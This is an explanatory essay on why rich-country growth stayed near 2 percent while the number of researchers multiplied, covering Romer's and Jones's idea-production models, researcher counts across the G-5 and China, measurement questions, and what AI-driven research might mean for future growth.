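# Why growth in rich countries stayed flat while the number of researchers multiplied, and what this implies for AI-driven research

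## Why would more researchers be expected to speed up growth?

Economic growth is the yearly percentage rise in what a country produces, measured per person or per hour worked. In rich countries most of it comes from better technology, and much of that technology comes from research, so more researchers should speed up growth. *Growth and Ideas* (Charles Jones, 2004) reports that the United States, Japan, West Germany, Britain and France, known as the G-5, together had more than eight times as many scientists and engineers doing research in 1993 as in 1950. Yet income per person in the United States grew by about 2 percent a year on average over that period, about as fast as it had since the 1870s.

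### Growth, technology and the frontier

Growth of 2 percent a year doubles income in about 35 years. At about that rate, output per person in the United States rose from around $3,000 in 1870 to more than $50,000 in 2014, in 2009 prices (Jones, 2015, *The Facts of Economic Growth*). Some of that rise came from more machines and more schooling. To separate the causes, economists subtract from output growth what extra capital and a better-trained workforce can explain, and call the remainder growth in total factor productivity, or TFP. Jones estimates that output per hour in American private business grew 2.5 percent a year between 1948 and 2013. Capital, measured relative to output, contributed 0.1 percentage points of this, changes in the education and make-up of the workforce contributed 0.3, and TFP contributed 2.0, or 80 percent of the total.

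TFP is commonly used as a rough proxy for technology. It is calculated as a remainder, so it includes whatever the other terms miss, which is why the economist Moses Abramovitz called it a "measure of our ignorance". For example, a country can raise its TFP without inventing anything if it stops turning able women away from medicine and law.

The link between research and growth is easier to see in frontier economies. They already use the best available technology, so their TFP can keep rising only if somebody finds new ideas. A country behind the frontier can grow for decades by adopting what others have worked out. Taiwan's growth, for example, owes much to discoveries made elsewhere, and the number of Taiwanese researchers explains little of it. Economists therefore usually use the United States to represent the frontier, and compare its growth with total research across the leading countries.

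### Why an idea is unlike a machine

The modern theory starts with *Endogenous Technological Change* (Romer, 1990), the paper for which Paul Romer won the Nobel Prize in 2018. It builds on a distinction from public finance between rival and nonrival goods. A good is rival if one person's use of it keeps others from using it, as with a barrel of oil or an hour of a surgeon's time. Ideas are nonrival because any number of people can use calculus, or the formula of a vaccine, at once. *The Outlook for Long-Term Economic Growth* (Jones, 2023) gives the example that a million workers need a million computers to become more productive, while one new idea, such as how to harness electricity, can make all of them more productive.

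Romer's example was a firm that makes hard disk drives. It spends 10,000 hours of engineering time designing a 20-megabyte drive, then builds a factory, hires 100 workers and makes 100,000 drives a year. To double its output, it needs a second factory and another 100 workers, but not a second design. If the firm had instead spent 20,000 hours on the design, it might have come up with a 30-megabyte drive that the same factory could make. With two factories, it would then make twice as many drives, each with 1.5 times the capacity, so total storage would triple. Doubling every input, including the design work, would therefore triple the output. Economists call this increasing returns to scale, and it occurs because a design can be used in any number of factories once it has been invented.

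Ideas can sustain growth in a way that machines and skills alone cannot. A second computer on the same desk adds less than the first did. Skills are limited because a person has only so many years to acquire them, and they are lost when that person dies. A design or a theorem outlasts its creator, and the stock of ideas has no obvious limit. Because everyone can use the same idea at once, income per person depends on the total number of ideas, whereas with machines it depends on the number per worker.

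But if competition drives the price of a disk drive down to the cost of making one more, nothing is left to pay for the design. Romer's model therefore gives inventors a patent, which lets them charge more than that cost. Firms then invest in research for profit, and a government can get more research by subsidising it. The patent only stops others from making the product. Anyone may still read it and use what they learn to design something else, so every invention makes later inventors a little more productive.

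### Romer's equation

Romer turned this into a rule for how fast the stock of ideas grows. In slightly simplified notation it is

growth rate of A = θ × S

where A is the stock of ideas, S is research effort (here simply the number of researchers) and θ is a constant. Romer counted researchers by their training as well as their number, which makes no difference to the argument. In his model income per person eventually grows at the same rate as A.

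An economy with 1,000 designs and 100 researchers, each producing a fifth of a design a year, adds 20 designs annually, or 2 percent. With 200 researchers it would add 40, or 4 percent. The next year, those 200 researchers would have 1,040 designs to learn from. Romer assumed that this would make each of them 4 percent more productive, so they would add 41.6 designs, which is again 4 percent. Once the stock reached 10,000, they would be adding 400 a year. Doubling the number of researchers once would therefore double the growth rate permanently. Applying this to trade, Romer concluded that two identical economies that join up, and so share one pool of research, would grow permanently faster than either would alone.

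The expectation that more researchers would speed up growth depends on assuming that each researcher's output rises in exact proportion to the stock of ideas. Romer acknowledged that "unbounded growth is more like an assumption than a result of the model". If researchers' productivity rose more slowly than the stock of ideas, growth would tail off. He thought evidence should settle the question, and chose the proportional form partly because it made the algebra easy and partly because he saw nothing in recent history to suggest that research opportunities were diminishing. He also held the total supply of skilled people fixed, so his model economy grew at a steady rate and didn't cover the case of an ever-growing research force.

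The prediction fits long-run history fairly well. In the figures Jones collected for Western Europe and the United States, income per person grew by 0.15 percent a year between 1500 and 1820, 1.24 percent between 1820 and 1900, and 1.94 percent between 1900 and 2006. Population rose about fivefold between 1820 and 2006, and more people had more ideas as growth sped up. The prediction does worse within the twentieth century, when the research force grew fastest yet growth in the leading economy almost stopped accelerating.

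### Jones's objection

Jones made the case in two 1995 papers. *Time Series Tests of Endogenous Growth Models* (Jones, 1995) begins by fitting a straight line to the logarithm of American income per person from 1880 to 1929 and extending it to 1987. The resulting forecast for 1987 is only about 5 percent too high, so nothing that happened to the American economy in between had permanently raised the growth rate by much.

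This gives a test for any theory in which an increase in some variable permanently raises growth. If the variable has risen for decades, growth must have risen too, unless something else happened to cancel the effect. Jones applied the test to two groups of models.

In AK models, where output equals a constant A times capital K, a country that invests a larger share of its income grows faster forever. Investment shares had risen in many rich countries since 1950, but growth rates had not. Jones estimated that a permanent rise in investment speeds up growth for at most eight to ten years.

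The other group consisted of Romer's model and those that Gene Grossman and Elhanan Helpman, and Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, published soon after it. In Romer's model inventors add new goods, while in the others they may instead improve existing ones. But all of these models rest on some version of the equation above, and the data contradicted it. The number of American scientists and engineers in research had risen more than fivefold since 1950, which according to the equation should have raised growth from 2 percent to 10 percent. Instead, TFP growth showed no clear trend in the United States or Germany, and it had fallen in France and Japan.

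The growth figures are noisy enough that American growth could conceivably have doubled, but it could not have risen fivefold. Jones's 95 percent confidence interval for the change in average growth between 1880–1929 and 1950–1987 runs from a fall of 1.69 percentage points to a rise of 1.88. It is also hard to imagine another force offsetting the effect of more researchers, because that force would have had to grow exponentially, in step with their number. A better objection is that ideas cross borders, so counting one country's researchers is the wrong measure. Jones accepted this but replied that it doesn't change the result, because the number of researchers rose steeply in every country he looked at, and therefore in all of them together.

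The evidence contradicted the exact proportionality in Romer's equation, but not his assumptions that ideas are nonrival and that research is done for profit. Jones's companion paper, *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth* (1995), kept both assumptions and changed the equation so that progress gets harder as technology advances, which made it consistent with the evidence. Many economists disliked the new model's conclusion that long-run growth depends on things like population growth and that a research subsidy cannot raise it permanently.

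### Level effects and growth effects

Such a subsidy would still make people richer. It would have a level effect, which leaves income permanently higher but speeds up growth only for a time, whereas a growth effect raises the growth rate permanently. If income would otherwise grow by 2 percent a year, a reform that raised growth to 3 percent for ten years before it returned to 2 would have a level effect, and one that kept it at 3 percent would have a growth effect.

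| Years after the reform | No reform | Level effect | Growth effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 122 | 134 | 134 |
| 50 | 269 | 297 | 438 |
| 100 | 724 | 799 | 1,922 |

The level effect raises income by 10 percent in every year after the tenth. The growth effect raises income by 63 percent after fifty years, and after a century income is more than two and a half times what it would have been. But the two columns are identical for the first ten years, so nobody living through that decade could tell from the growth figures which reform they had.

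Level effects can be modest. Jones estimates that when a country permanently raises investment by one percentage point of its income, output per person ends up about 1 percent higher, with nearly all of the gain arriving within six years. Level effects can also take a very long time to appear in full. Jones conceded in *Growth and Ideas* that if progress gets harder only very slowly, an economy will behave almost as Romer's equation implies for a long time. The evidence against exact proportionality is strong, but it does not show how far from proportional the true relation is, which may matter more to anyone planning over thirty or fifty years.

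The puzzle remains even if more research doesn't permanently raise the growth rate. Jones (2002) pointed out in *Sources of U.S. Economic Growth in a World of Ideas* that even in older theories, a large rise in research and schooling should produce unusually fast growth for a while. Yet US growth has been nearly constant.

### Why it matters for AI, and what might explain it

The share of a population that does research cannot rise forever, so in the long run the number of human researchers can grow no faster than the population. AI systems that do research would loosen that limit, because software is nonrival and running another copy takes only computing power. If they multiplied the world's research effort by ten, Romer's equation implies that growth would rise from 2 percent a year to 20 and stay there. If Jones's correction is right, the same increase would raise the level of income,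 perhaps by a great deal, but growth would eventually fall back unless research effort kept multiplying. In 2023 Jones thought that AI could raise growth but was far from certain that it would. Steam engines, electricity and semiconductors had each automated a good deal of work without changing the American growth rate. He suggested that a new technology of that kind every few decades might be what had kept growth at 2 percent, and that AI might be the next. How much AI would raise growth depends on why the earlier increase in researchers did so little to raise it.

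Economists have proposed four kinds of explanation for why growth didn't speed up. Ideas may get harder to find as technology advances, so that each further percent of progress takes more research than the last. The extra researchers may have spread out over a growing number of products, leaving no more working on each product than before, as Young (1998) proposed in *Growth Without Scale Effects*. Researchers may have become less productive for reasons unrelated to a shortage of ideas, such as the way universities and firms organise their work. Or research may produce as many ideas as ever, but each may now add less to economic growth.

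## How much did research effort rise, and did growth stay flat?

All four explanations assume that research effort rose steeply and growth did not. The usual figures for both come from Jones's 2002 paper. The number of researchers in the G-5 countries rose eightfold between 1950 and 1993, or 4.8 percent a year. Employment in those countries grew only 1.2 percent a year, so research intensity, the share of the workforce doing research, more than quadrupled. Output per hour in the United States meanwhile grew 2.0 percent a year.

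### The G-5 count

*Data Appendix for "Sources of U.S. Economic Growth in a World of Ideas"* (Jones, 2000) reports that the G-5 countries had 251,000 scientists and engineers in research in 1950 and 2,005,000 in 1993. The share of workers doing research rose from one in 630 to one in 133. It grew fastest at the start and had almost tripled by 1968. The American count fell from 560,000 in 1967 to 513,000 in 1972, as the space programme and the defence build-up wound down, and did not pass its old peak until 1977. The other four countries added enough researchers that the G-5 total still rose every year.

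The early figures are partly guesswork because Jones had no usable counts for France, West Germany, Japan and the United Kingdom before 1965. He assumed that each country had the same research intensity relative to the United States in 1950 as in 1965. Even if those four countries already had as many researchers in 1950 as in 1965, the G-5 total would still have risen 4.4-fold by 1993. American records go back to 1950 with only a few gaps, and the American count alone rose sixfold.

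The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, is the best source for later years. It counts researchers in full-time equivalents, so two people who each spend half their time on research count as one. BMFTR's *R&D personnel in selected EU and OECD countries*, a table from Germany's research ministry, gives the OECD counts as of September 2025. The United States had 805,000 researchers in 1993 by the OECD's count and 963,000 in Jones's data, so joining the two series directly would create a false drop. It is safer to use Jones's data for the rise up to 1993 and the OECD's for the rise since then.

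| Researchers, thousands | 1950 (Jones) | 1993 (Jones) | Rise | 1993 (OECD) | Latest | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 160 | 963 | 6.0× | 805 | 1,682 (2022) | 2.1× |
| Japan | 35 | 527 | 15.1× | 527 | 699 (2023) | 1.3× |
| Germany | 20 | 230 | 11.7× | 230 | 500 (2023) | 2.2× |
| France | 15 | 146 | 9.9× | 146 | 354 (2023) | 2.4× |
| United Kingdom | 23 | 140 | 6.2× | 131 | 296 (2017) | 2.3× |
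| Total | 251 | 2,005 | 8.0× | 1,839 | 3,531 | 1.9× |

The German ministry's table omits France, so both French figures for 1993 come from Jones. The latest French figure comes from the French Ministry of Higher Education and Research. Its *Dépenses de recherche et développement expérimental en France* (2025) classes 69 percent of the country's 513,200 research staff as researchers. Germany's figures include the former East Germany from 1991, but this adds little to the total.

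The G-5 research force has nearly doubled again since 1993. Combined with the earlier rise, that is roughly a fifteenfold increase since 1950, which would imply growth of 30 percent a year under Romer's equation. The research force has grown more slowly since 1993, though, at a little over 2 percent a year, down from 4.8 percent. Part of this slowdown may not be real, because the British figure stops at 2017. BMBF's *R&D personnel in selected EU and OECD countries*, an earlier edition of the German table, explains that Britain revised its numbers after finding that its surveys had missed many businesses that do research, and that the OECD database did not yet include the revision. Its notes also describe the American totals before 2022 as OECD estimates.

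The share of workers who are researchers has also kept rising. By the OECD's count, researchers made up about 0.67 percent of American workers in 1993 and 1.05 percent in 2022. In the average OECD country, the share rose from 0.8 percent in 2015 to 1.1 percent in 2024 (OECD 2026).

### China's entry

The G-5 countries represent world research less well than they once did. Eurostat's *R&D personnel* (2026) puts China at 3.01 million researchers in 2023, more than twice as many as ten years earlier and nearly as many as the G-5 combined. *Discovery*, from the US government's science statistics agency, NCSES, puts research and development spending in 2024 at $1,028 billion in China and $1,009 billion in the United States. The G-5 together spent about $1.6 trillion, or 43 percent of the world total of $3.8 trillion that the OECD (2026) estimated in March.

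These comparisons convert currencies by what they can buy at home, using price surveys designed for the whole economy rather than for laboratories. At market exchange rates, China spends only about half as much on research as the United States, up from 8 percent in 2004.

There is no consistent long-run count of Chinese researchers. China's counts did not follow the OECD definition until after 2008, according to Japan's science ministry (MEXT, 2023). CEIC's *China Number of Researchers and Personnel on Research and Development* gives 126,000 business researchers in 1991 and 1.54 million in 2022. Some of that rise may come from the change in definition. China Services Info's *China leads world in full-time equivalent of R&D personnel* reports 6.35 million for 2022, but that total includes technicians and support staff, who outnumber researchers in China.

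Jones included only countries close enough to the frontier to push it forward. Few economists would have put China among them in 1993, but it is harder to leave out now. Between 2022 and 2024, Chinese scientists produced 84,392 papers a year that ranked among the most-cited tenth in the natural sciences, against 29,911 from the United States, according to Nippon.com's *Despite High Spending, Japan Trails Global Leaders in Top-Cited Science Papers* (2026). Citations measure influence on other scientists, not on output per hour, so these counts don't settle whether China should be included. But if China counts fully today and counted for nothing in 1950, the research force has grown about 28-fold instead of fifteenfold. Leaving China out is therefore the cautious choice, because including it makes flat growth harder to explain.

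### The American growth record

American growth has been steady only on average. Jones's 2002 paper puts growth in income per person at 2.20 percent a year in the 1950s and 1960s and 1.74 percent between 1970 and 1994. Jones's 2015 paper, with data to 2014, gives 2.50 percent a year from 1950 to 1973, 1.82 percent from 1973 to 1995, 2.55 percent during the dot-com boom of 1995 to 2001, and 1.72 percent from 2001 to 2007. Between 1870 and 1929, before most research jobs existed, the rate was 1.76 percent.

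Productivity in private business swung more widely.

| Period | Output per hour, % a year | Contribution of TFP, points |
|---|---|---|
| 1948–1973 | 3.3 | 3.2 |
| 1973–1990 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| 1990–1995 | 1.6 | 0.7 |
| 1995–2000 | 3.0 | 2.3 |
| 2000–2007 | 2.7 | 2.2 |
| 2007–2013 | 1.7 | 1.1 |

These rates are higher than the 2.0 percent for the whole economy partly because they leave out government, where statisticians more or less assume that productivity does not grow. After 1973 growth in output per hour halved and TFP growth fell by three quarters, and economists still disagree about why. Over the next twenty years the G-5 research force doubled, from 1.0 million to 2.0 million. Growth then recovered for about a decade and slowed again.

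Calling postwar growth "flat" is therefore generous, though the description is more accurate for the whole period since 1870. There is no lasting acceleration in any version of the figures.

The flat growth rate is also specific to the United States. France, West Germany, Japan and, to a lesser degree, the United Kingdom came out of the Second World War well behind the United States, grew quickly while they caught up, and then slowed. Average growth across the five countries would therefore show a long decline, but this would not mean that the world was producing fewer ideas. Catch-up also affects the count of researchers. Some of the engineers in Japan's count for the 1950s must have been adapting foreign designs, so the number advancing the frontier in 1950 was probably below 251,000.

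### Research outside the official definition

Eurostat follows the OECD's Frascati Manual, which defines researchers as professionals who conceive or create new knowledge. The OECD includes engineers and managers who design and oversee research projects, in companies as well as universities. The American definition behind Jones's data is narrower. It covers only science and engineering, and emphasises work that requires the equivalent of a four-year degree. Jones points out that this leaves out people who invent new fruit drinks, and probably the early work of Steve Jobs, Bill Gates and Marc Andreessen.

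A narrow definition of research doesn't distort the growth in researcher numbers if it misses the same proportion every year. If official counts included half of all researchers in 1950 and half in 1993, the true number still rose eightfold. But the proportion counted would have risen if informal research turned into formal research. A mechanic who improved machines on the shop floor in 1950 was not counted as a researcher, but an engineer who did the same job in a company laboratory in 1993 was. Jones accepts that this may have exaggerated the rise.

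Undercounting could explain the puzzle away only if true research effort had not risen at all. The G-5 would have needed about 1.75 million uncounted researchers in 1950, or seven for each one in the statistics, and none by 1993. The 1950 figure is conceivable, since it was only 1.1 percent of the workforce, but it is very hard to believe that none remained by 1993. The young Gates and Jobs were doing such uncounted work in the 1970s, and Andreessen later still. Jones shows that American investment in what the national accounts call intellectual property, which includes software, films and books as well as research and development, rose from less than 1 percent of GDP in 1929 to nearly 5 percent in recent years. Much of the increase since about 1990 came from software and entertainment. Creative work outside the laboratory has therefore grown too, and a broader definition of research might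 even make the rise steeper.

Jones tested a milder error, in which true research intensity grew by 1.8 percent a year, half the measured rate of 3.6 percent. This barely changed his estimate of how much research and schooling had contributed to American growth. It also leaves most of the puzzle in place. Because employment was growing too, the number of researchers would still have risen more than 3.6-fold by 1993, and Romer's equation would still predict growth of over 7 percent a year. Jones also doubted that the error was that large. If it were, each 1 percent of extra research would have to raise output per hour by 0.43 percent in the long run to match actual growth, but his statistical estimates went no higher than about a third of a percent.

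### Defence and space

Military and space research raises a different problem, because its output has no market price. National accountants value a missile defence system or a Moon landing at what it cost to produce, so the work shows no productivity growth, however clever it is. Counting its researchers adds to measured research effort without adding their direct results to measured growth, which is why many studies of research and productivity exclude defence and space.

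Leaving out defence research removes most of the bulge in the American series between 1955 and 1975, and the remaining spending rises more steadily as a share of GDP. Since the 1960s, when government research spending peaked relative to GDP, that share has shrunk, so the civilian part has grown faster than the total. But excluding all defence research would also go too far, because some of it had large civilian uses. Jones cites the World Wide Web as a reason to include it.

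Even if every American researcher in 1993 had been working on weapons or rockets, the other four G-5 countries would still have had 1.04 million researchers between them, four times the G-5 total for 1950. Defence accounted for 77 percent of the research and development done in the American government's own facilities in the 2025 fiscal year, according to NCSES's *R&D Performance within Department of Defense Facilities Increased 16%* (2026). But those facilities spent $52.9 billion in all, about a twentieth of the national total. The $52.9 billion excludes military contracts with private companies.

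### Growth missing from the statistics

The other possibility is that growth did speed up but was mismeasured. To measure growth, statisticians have to separate increases in spending into higher prices and more or better goods. If a new phone costs 10 percent more than the old one but is 30 percent better, its price has really fallen, but a statistician who overlooks the improvement will record inflation. New goods are even harder to account for. When a product disappears from the shops, statisticians often assume that its price would have risen in line with the prices of the products that survived. If it disappeared because something much better replaced it, this assumption leaves out the improvement, which is the kind of progress that research produces. Aghion, Bergeaud, Boppart, Klenow and Li call this missing growth.

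Few people doubt that some growth goes unmeasured. But if the statistics understate the growth rate by the same amount every year, true growth is higher and just as flat. Jones considered the case where output per hour really grew by 3 percent a year instead of 2. It would then have risen 3.6-fold between 1950 and 1993 instead of 2.4-fold, but his account of where growth came from would be almost the same.

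Measurement error could hide an acceleration in growth only if the error itself grew over time. If growth was 2 percent in 1950 and rose in proportion to the number of researchers, it would have reached 16 percent by 1993, and the official figures would have been missing 14 percentage points a year. At 16 percent growth, output per hour doubles in less than five years, and people would have noticed that even if the price indexes were wrong.

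A smaller rise in the error is quite plausible, because people now spend more on things whose quality is hard to measure. Health care, for example, rose from 5 percent of American GDP in 1960 to 17 percent in recent years, by Jones's figures. If the true output of health care had always grown ten percentage points a year faster than the statistics record, which is surely too much, the growth missing from the whole economy would have risen from 0.5 points a year to 1.7. That increase could more than offset the fall in growth per person after 1970, which was about half a point. So mismeasurement might account for much of that slowdown, and true growth might have been steadier than the statistics show, but it would still be far from the acceleration that Romer's equation predicts.

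In other ways, measured growth overstates what the extra researchers produced, because it includes the gains from opening professions such as medicine and law to more people. In 1960, 94 percent of American doctors and lawyers were white men, and by 2008 the share had fallen to 62 percent. Jones and three colleagues estimated that the better use of talent from such changes explains 15 to 20 percent of the growth in output per worker over that period.

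Patent counts offer a rough check that does not depend on price statistics. American inventors received about as many patents in 1985 as in 1950 or 1915, although the country had far more researchers by 1985. The number of patents has risen steeply since the 1980s, but economic growth has not risen to match. Either patents have become a worse measure of ideas, or each one now matters less.

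## How can a growing research force produce only constant growth?

If ideas get harder to find as technology advances, a fixed number of researchers will produce slower and slower growth, and countries have to keep adding researchers to keep growth constant. The rise in G-5 researchers would then explain why American growth did not fall, and we would have no reason to expect that growth should have sped up.

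Jones's 1995 model, which builds on this assumption, is called the semi-endogenous growth model. Growth is endogenous because it comes from research that people choose to do, but only partly, because the long-run rate depends on things economists usually take as given, above all how fast the population grows.

### The idea production function

The model replaces Romer's equation with

growth rate of A = θ × S^λ × A^(−β)

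where A is again the stock of ideas, S is research effort, and the sign ^ means "to the power of".

The constant θ sets how much growth a given research force produces at a given level of technology. It affects how rich the economy is but not how fast it grows in the long run.

λ allows for duplicated work. If two laboratories race to find the same vaccine, the one that finishes second may add very little. With λ equal to one, twice as many researchers produce twice as much growth at that moment. With λ equal to one half they produce only 1.4 times as much, and it takes four times as many researchers to double growth. Jones treated values between a quarter and one as reasonable in his 2002 paper.

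β measures how fast progress gets harder. If it is zero, the last term drops out and, with λ equal to one, Romer's equation returns. If β is one, then every time technology doubles, it takes twice as much research to keep growth at the same rate. If β is 3.1, it takes 8.6 times as much. A β above one also means that each researcher adds less to the stock of ideas in absolute terms, and not only as a percentage, so earlier discoveries hinder later ones more than they help. *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (Jones, 2022) puts β at about 3 for the American economy as a whole, assuming no duplication, though estimates for particular industries vary widely.

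The equation assumes that β never changes, and nobody knows whether that is true. Jones chose this form because it is convenient and roughly fits the past. He pointed out that discoveries might come in bursts separated by long lulls, or speed up until there is nothing left to find.

### Why growth settles at a constant rate

Growth stays constant when research effort rises just fast enough to offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas. S^λ grows at λ times the growth rate of S, and A^β grows at β times the growth rate of A. Setting these equal gives

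steady growth rate of A = λ × growth rate of S ÷ β

If λ is 1 and β is 3.1, research effort has to grow by 3.1 percent a year, doubling every 22 years, for technology to grow by 1 percent a year.

The economy tends towards this rate whether growth starts above or below it. If technology were growing by 2 percent a year, the difficulty of finding ideas would rise by 6.2 percent a year while research effort rose by only 3.1 percent, so growth would slow. If technology were growing by half a percent a year, research effort would rise faster than the difficulty, and growth would pick up.

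Growth therefore depends on how fast the number of researchers is rising, not on how many there are. By Jones's measure, American TFP, which stands in for A, rose about 1.5 percent a year between 1950 and 1993. Dividing that by the 4.8 percent yearly rise in G-5 researchers gives 0.30, the value of λ ÷ β that would reconcile the two. Without duplication, λ would be 1 and β about 3.3. If λ were one half, β would be about 1.7 and the data would fit equally well, because the long-run trends determine only the ratio.

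If research effort stopped growing, technology would keep advancing, but more and more slowly. With β at 3.1 and technology initially growing 1 percent a year, the growth rate would halve in 32 years. After a century, technology would be 1.58 times as advanced as at the start, compared with 2.7 times if growth had stayed at 1 percent a year.

### What happens when research effort doubles

Suppose technology is growing at 1 percent a year, with the same values of λ and β. Research effort then doubles overnight and keeps growing at 3.1 percent a year. Technology growth immediately jumps to 2 percent. But because technology is now advancing faster than it otherwise would have, ideas get harder to find sooner, and growth starts to fall back.

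| Years after the doubling | Growth of technology, % a year | Technology relative to its old path |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 1.58 | 1.08 |
| 25 | 1.30 | 1.15 |
| 50 | 1.12 | 1.21 |
| 100 | 1.02 | 1.24 |
| In the long run | 1.00 | 1.25 |

Half of the extra growth from doubling the research force is gone after about 13 years. Technology ends up 25 percent higher than it would have been. At that point ideas are twice as hard to find as on the old path, so twice as many researchers produce only 1 percent growth. The doubling has a level effect, which means it permanently raises the level of technology but not its long-run growth rate. In Romer's model, a single doubling from the same starting point would have kept growth at 2 percent. After fifty years, technology would have been 65 percent ahead of its old path, and the gap would still have been growing.

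The same reasoning works for a jump of any size. If research effort rises k-fold and then continues to grow at its old rate, with no duplication,

technology relative to its old path = [k − (k − 1) × e^(−β × g × t)]^(1/β)

where g is the growth rate before the jump, t is the number of years since, and e is about 2.718. The expression in square brackets shows how much harder ideas are to find than they would have been without the jump. It starts at one and approaches k, closing the remaining gap at a rate of β × g, or 3.1 percent a year in the example. Once it reaches k, the extra researchers are fully occupied with the extra difficulty. Growth in any year equals g × k divided by the same expression. If there is duplication, k^λ takes the place of k.

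A fourfold jump would leave technology 56 percent higher, since each doubling multiplies it by 1.25. The extra growth also fades faster after a larger jump. After a fourfold jump, growth would start at 4 percent, and half of the extra growth would be gone after seven years.

These results depend heavily on β. Jones calculates that growth that has jumped from 1 percent to 2 percent takes 14 years to fall halfway back if β is 3, 41 years if it is 1, and 203 years if it is 0.2. With β at 0.2, doubling research effort would eventually make technology 32 times as advanced as it would have been. Such an economy would be hard to tell from Romer's over any period a government might plan for.

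Duplication also affects the timing. If λ were one half and β were 1.55, steady growth would still be 1 percent and a doubling of researchers would still eventually raise technology by 25 percent. But growth would jump only to 1.4 percent, and half of the extra growth would take almost 35 years to disappear.

### Where American growth came from

Research effort rose year after year, partly because the workforce grew and partly because a larger share of workers did research. People also spent longer in school. Each of these changes should have temporarily raised economic growth, yet growth stayed roughly constant.

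Jones argued that the boosts overlapped. If research intensity rises by about the same percentage every year, a new boost arrives as the earlier ones fade, and growth can hold steady for decades at a rate the economy could not sustain if research intensity stayed constant. He called this a constant growth path. It looks the same in the growth figures as a balanced growth path, but only a balanced growth path can go on forever.

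He then estimated how much each change contributed to growth in output per hour between 1950 and 1993. In 2022 he published similar but rougher estimates for growth in income per person since the 1950s.

| Contribution to US growth, percentage points a year | Output per hour, 1950–1993 | Income per person, since the 1950s |
|---|---|---|
| More schooling | 0.63 | 0.5 |
| Rising research intensity | 0.97 | 0.7 |
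| Growing workforce or population | 0.32 | 0.3 |
| Better use of talent | not estimated | 0.3 |
| Larger share of people in work | not applicable | 0.2 |
| Capital and other | 0.08 | 0.0 |
| Total | 2.00 | 2.0 |

The schooling figure for 1950 to 1993 is the easiest to check. The average American adult had about 8.5 years of schooling in 1950 and 12.5 in 1993. Labour economists find that an extra year of schooling raises a worker's output by about 7 percent, so four extra years over the 43-year period work out to 0.63 percentage points of growth a year.

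For research, Jones needed to know how much output per hour rises in the long run when research effort rises by 1 percent. He chose 0.268 percent because it makes the contributions add up to exactly 2.00, so the fit can't count as evidence for the model. Research intensity grew by 3.6 percent a year and G-5 employment by 1.2 percent, which gives contributions of 0.97 and 0.32 percentage points.

The little evidence available comes from outside the accounting. Jones's separate statistical estimates of the same number range from 0.05 to 0.33, so 0.268 is plausible but towards the high end. Earlier studies attributed much less growth to research. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics preferred a figure of about 0.2 points a year, while Jones's two research terms add up to 1.29. He attributed most of the gap to the omission of federally funded research from many of those studies and to the Bureau's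 assumption that past research loses almost 9 percent of its value each year. If research earns society a return of 20 to 50 percent, as several studies had found, and the country spends 2 to 2.5 percent of its income on it, research contributes between 0.6 and 1.9 points in his units, a range that includes his figure.

The 2022 version has a similar weakness. Jones assumed that 1 percent more research raises income by a third of a percent and that the workforce grew by 1 percent a year, so population growth accounts for 0.3 percentage points of income growth. He attributed the growth he could not otherwise explain to research intensity. This implies that research intensity rose by only 2 percent a year, well below the 3.6 percent in his earlier paper. If he had used 3.6 percent, 1 percent more research would raise income by only about 0.2 percent, and population growth would account for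 about 0.2 points instead of 0.3. In either version, most American growth since 1950 came from changes that cannot continue indefinitely.

### Why 2 percent growth cannot last

Time spent in school, the share of workers in research, and how well talent is used all have upper limits. As they level off, their contributions to growth fade, leaving only population growth in the countries that do research. Jones's figures imply a long-run growth rate of about 0.3 percent a year, at which income would take about 230 years to double instead of 35.

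That number is uncertain. Jones cites two studies that used large movements of people to estimate how much a bigger population raises income. One covered European immigration to the United States between 1880 and 1920, and the other covered East Germans who settled in West Germany after the Second World War. Their estimates were two to four times as large as his one third, which would imply long-run growth of roughly 0.7 to 1.3 percent a year if population grew by 1 percent. He suspects they are too high for this purpose, because a region that gains people may also draw business away from other regions.

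The slowdown could also be a long way off. Schooling has already begun to level off. Americans born in the 1970s got almost 14 years of schooling, twice as much as those born in the 1880s, but later cohorts seem to have got slightly less. But research intensity has far more room to grow. About 1 percent of American workers are researchers, and if that share grew by 3.6 percent a year, it would take more than sixty years to reach 10 percent.

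Even after research intensity levels off, growth would decline only gradually. Jones calculated in 2002 that, with middling values for the two parameters, TFP growth would take about 26 years to fall halfway from its postwar average to its long-run rate. He also noted that much of American growth in the nineteenth century came from a rising ratio of capital to output, which the economic historian Paul David called a "grand traverse". When that rise ended, growth did not slow, because schooling and research took over. Another source of growth could replace them in turn, though the model doesn't guarantee it.

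Some signs suggest that the slowdown has started. The number of American researchers grew by 3.4 percent a year between 1981 and 2003 but by 2.1 percent between 2003 and 2018, according to Jones. Across the OECD, growth in researcher numbers fell from 4.1 to 2.8 percent. If these declines were permanent, economic growth would eventually fall by a third or a little more. TFP growth in American private business has fallen further and faster, from 1.1 percent a year in 1990–2003 to 0.6 percent since then, and in manufacturing it dropped from 1.6 to 0.4 percent, as Jones reported in 2023. Slower growth in research effort can therefore explain only part of the TFP slowdown. It explains hardly any if Chinese and Russian researchers are included, since the combined total grew almost as fast after 2003 as before.

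### Population growth as the limit

A long-run rate of 0.3 percent also assumes that the population of the research countries keeps growing by 1 percent a year. Women in high-income countries had an average of 1.7 children in 2015–2020, below the roughly 2.1 needed for a population to replace itself without immigration. If the population merely stopped growing and research intensity had levelled off, the growth rate would fall towards zero, but technology would still advance without limit, as in the example where research effort stops rising.

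If the population shrinks, there is a ceiling. Jones shows that when research effort falls by a constant percentage η every year, technology approaches

A today × [1 + β × g ÷ (λ × η)]^(1/β)

and never passes it. With growth of 1 percent at the start, no duplication, β at 3.1 and research effort falling by 1 percent a year, technology would never be more than 58 percent above its present level. That is exactly how far a constant research force would get in a century. The two match because a research force that shrinks by 1 percent a year will do only as much work in all the years to come as today's would do in a hundred.

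The same is true in Romer's model, because population size is crucial there too, as *The End of Economic Growth?* (Jones, 2020) points out. In the same example, with β at zero, technology would level off at 2.7 times its present level. Jones calls this outcome an "empty planet", in which living standards stagnate while the population gradually disappears.

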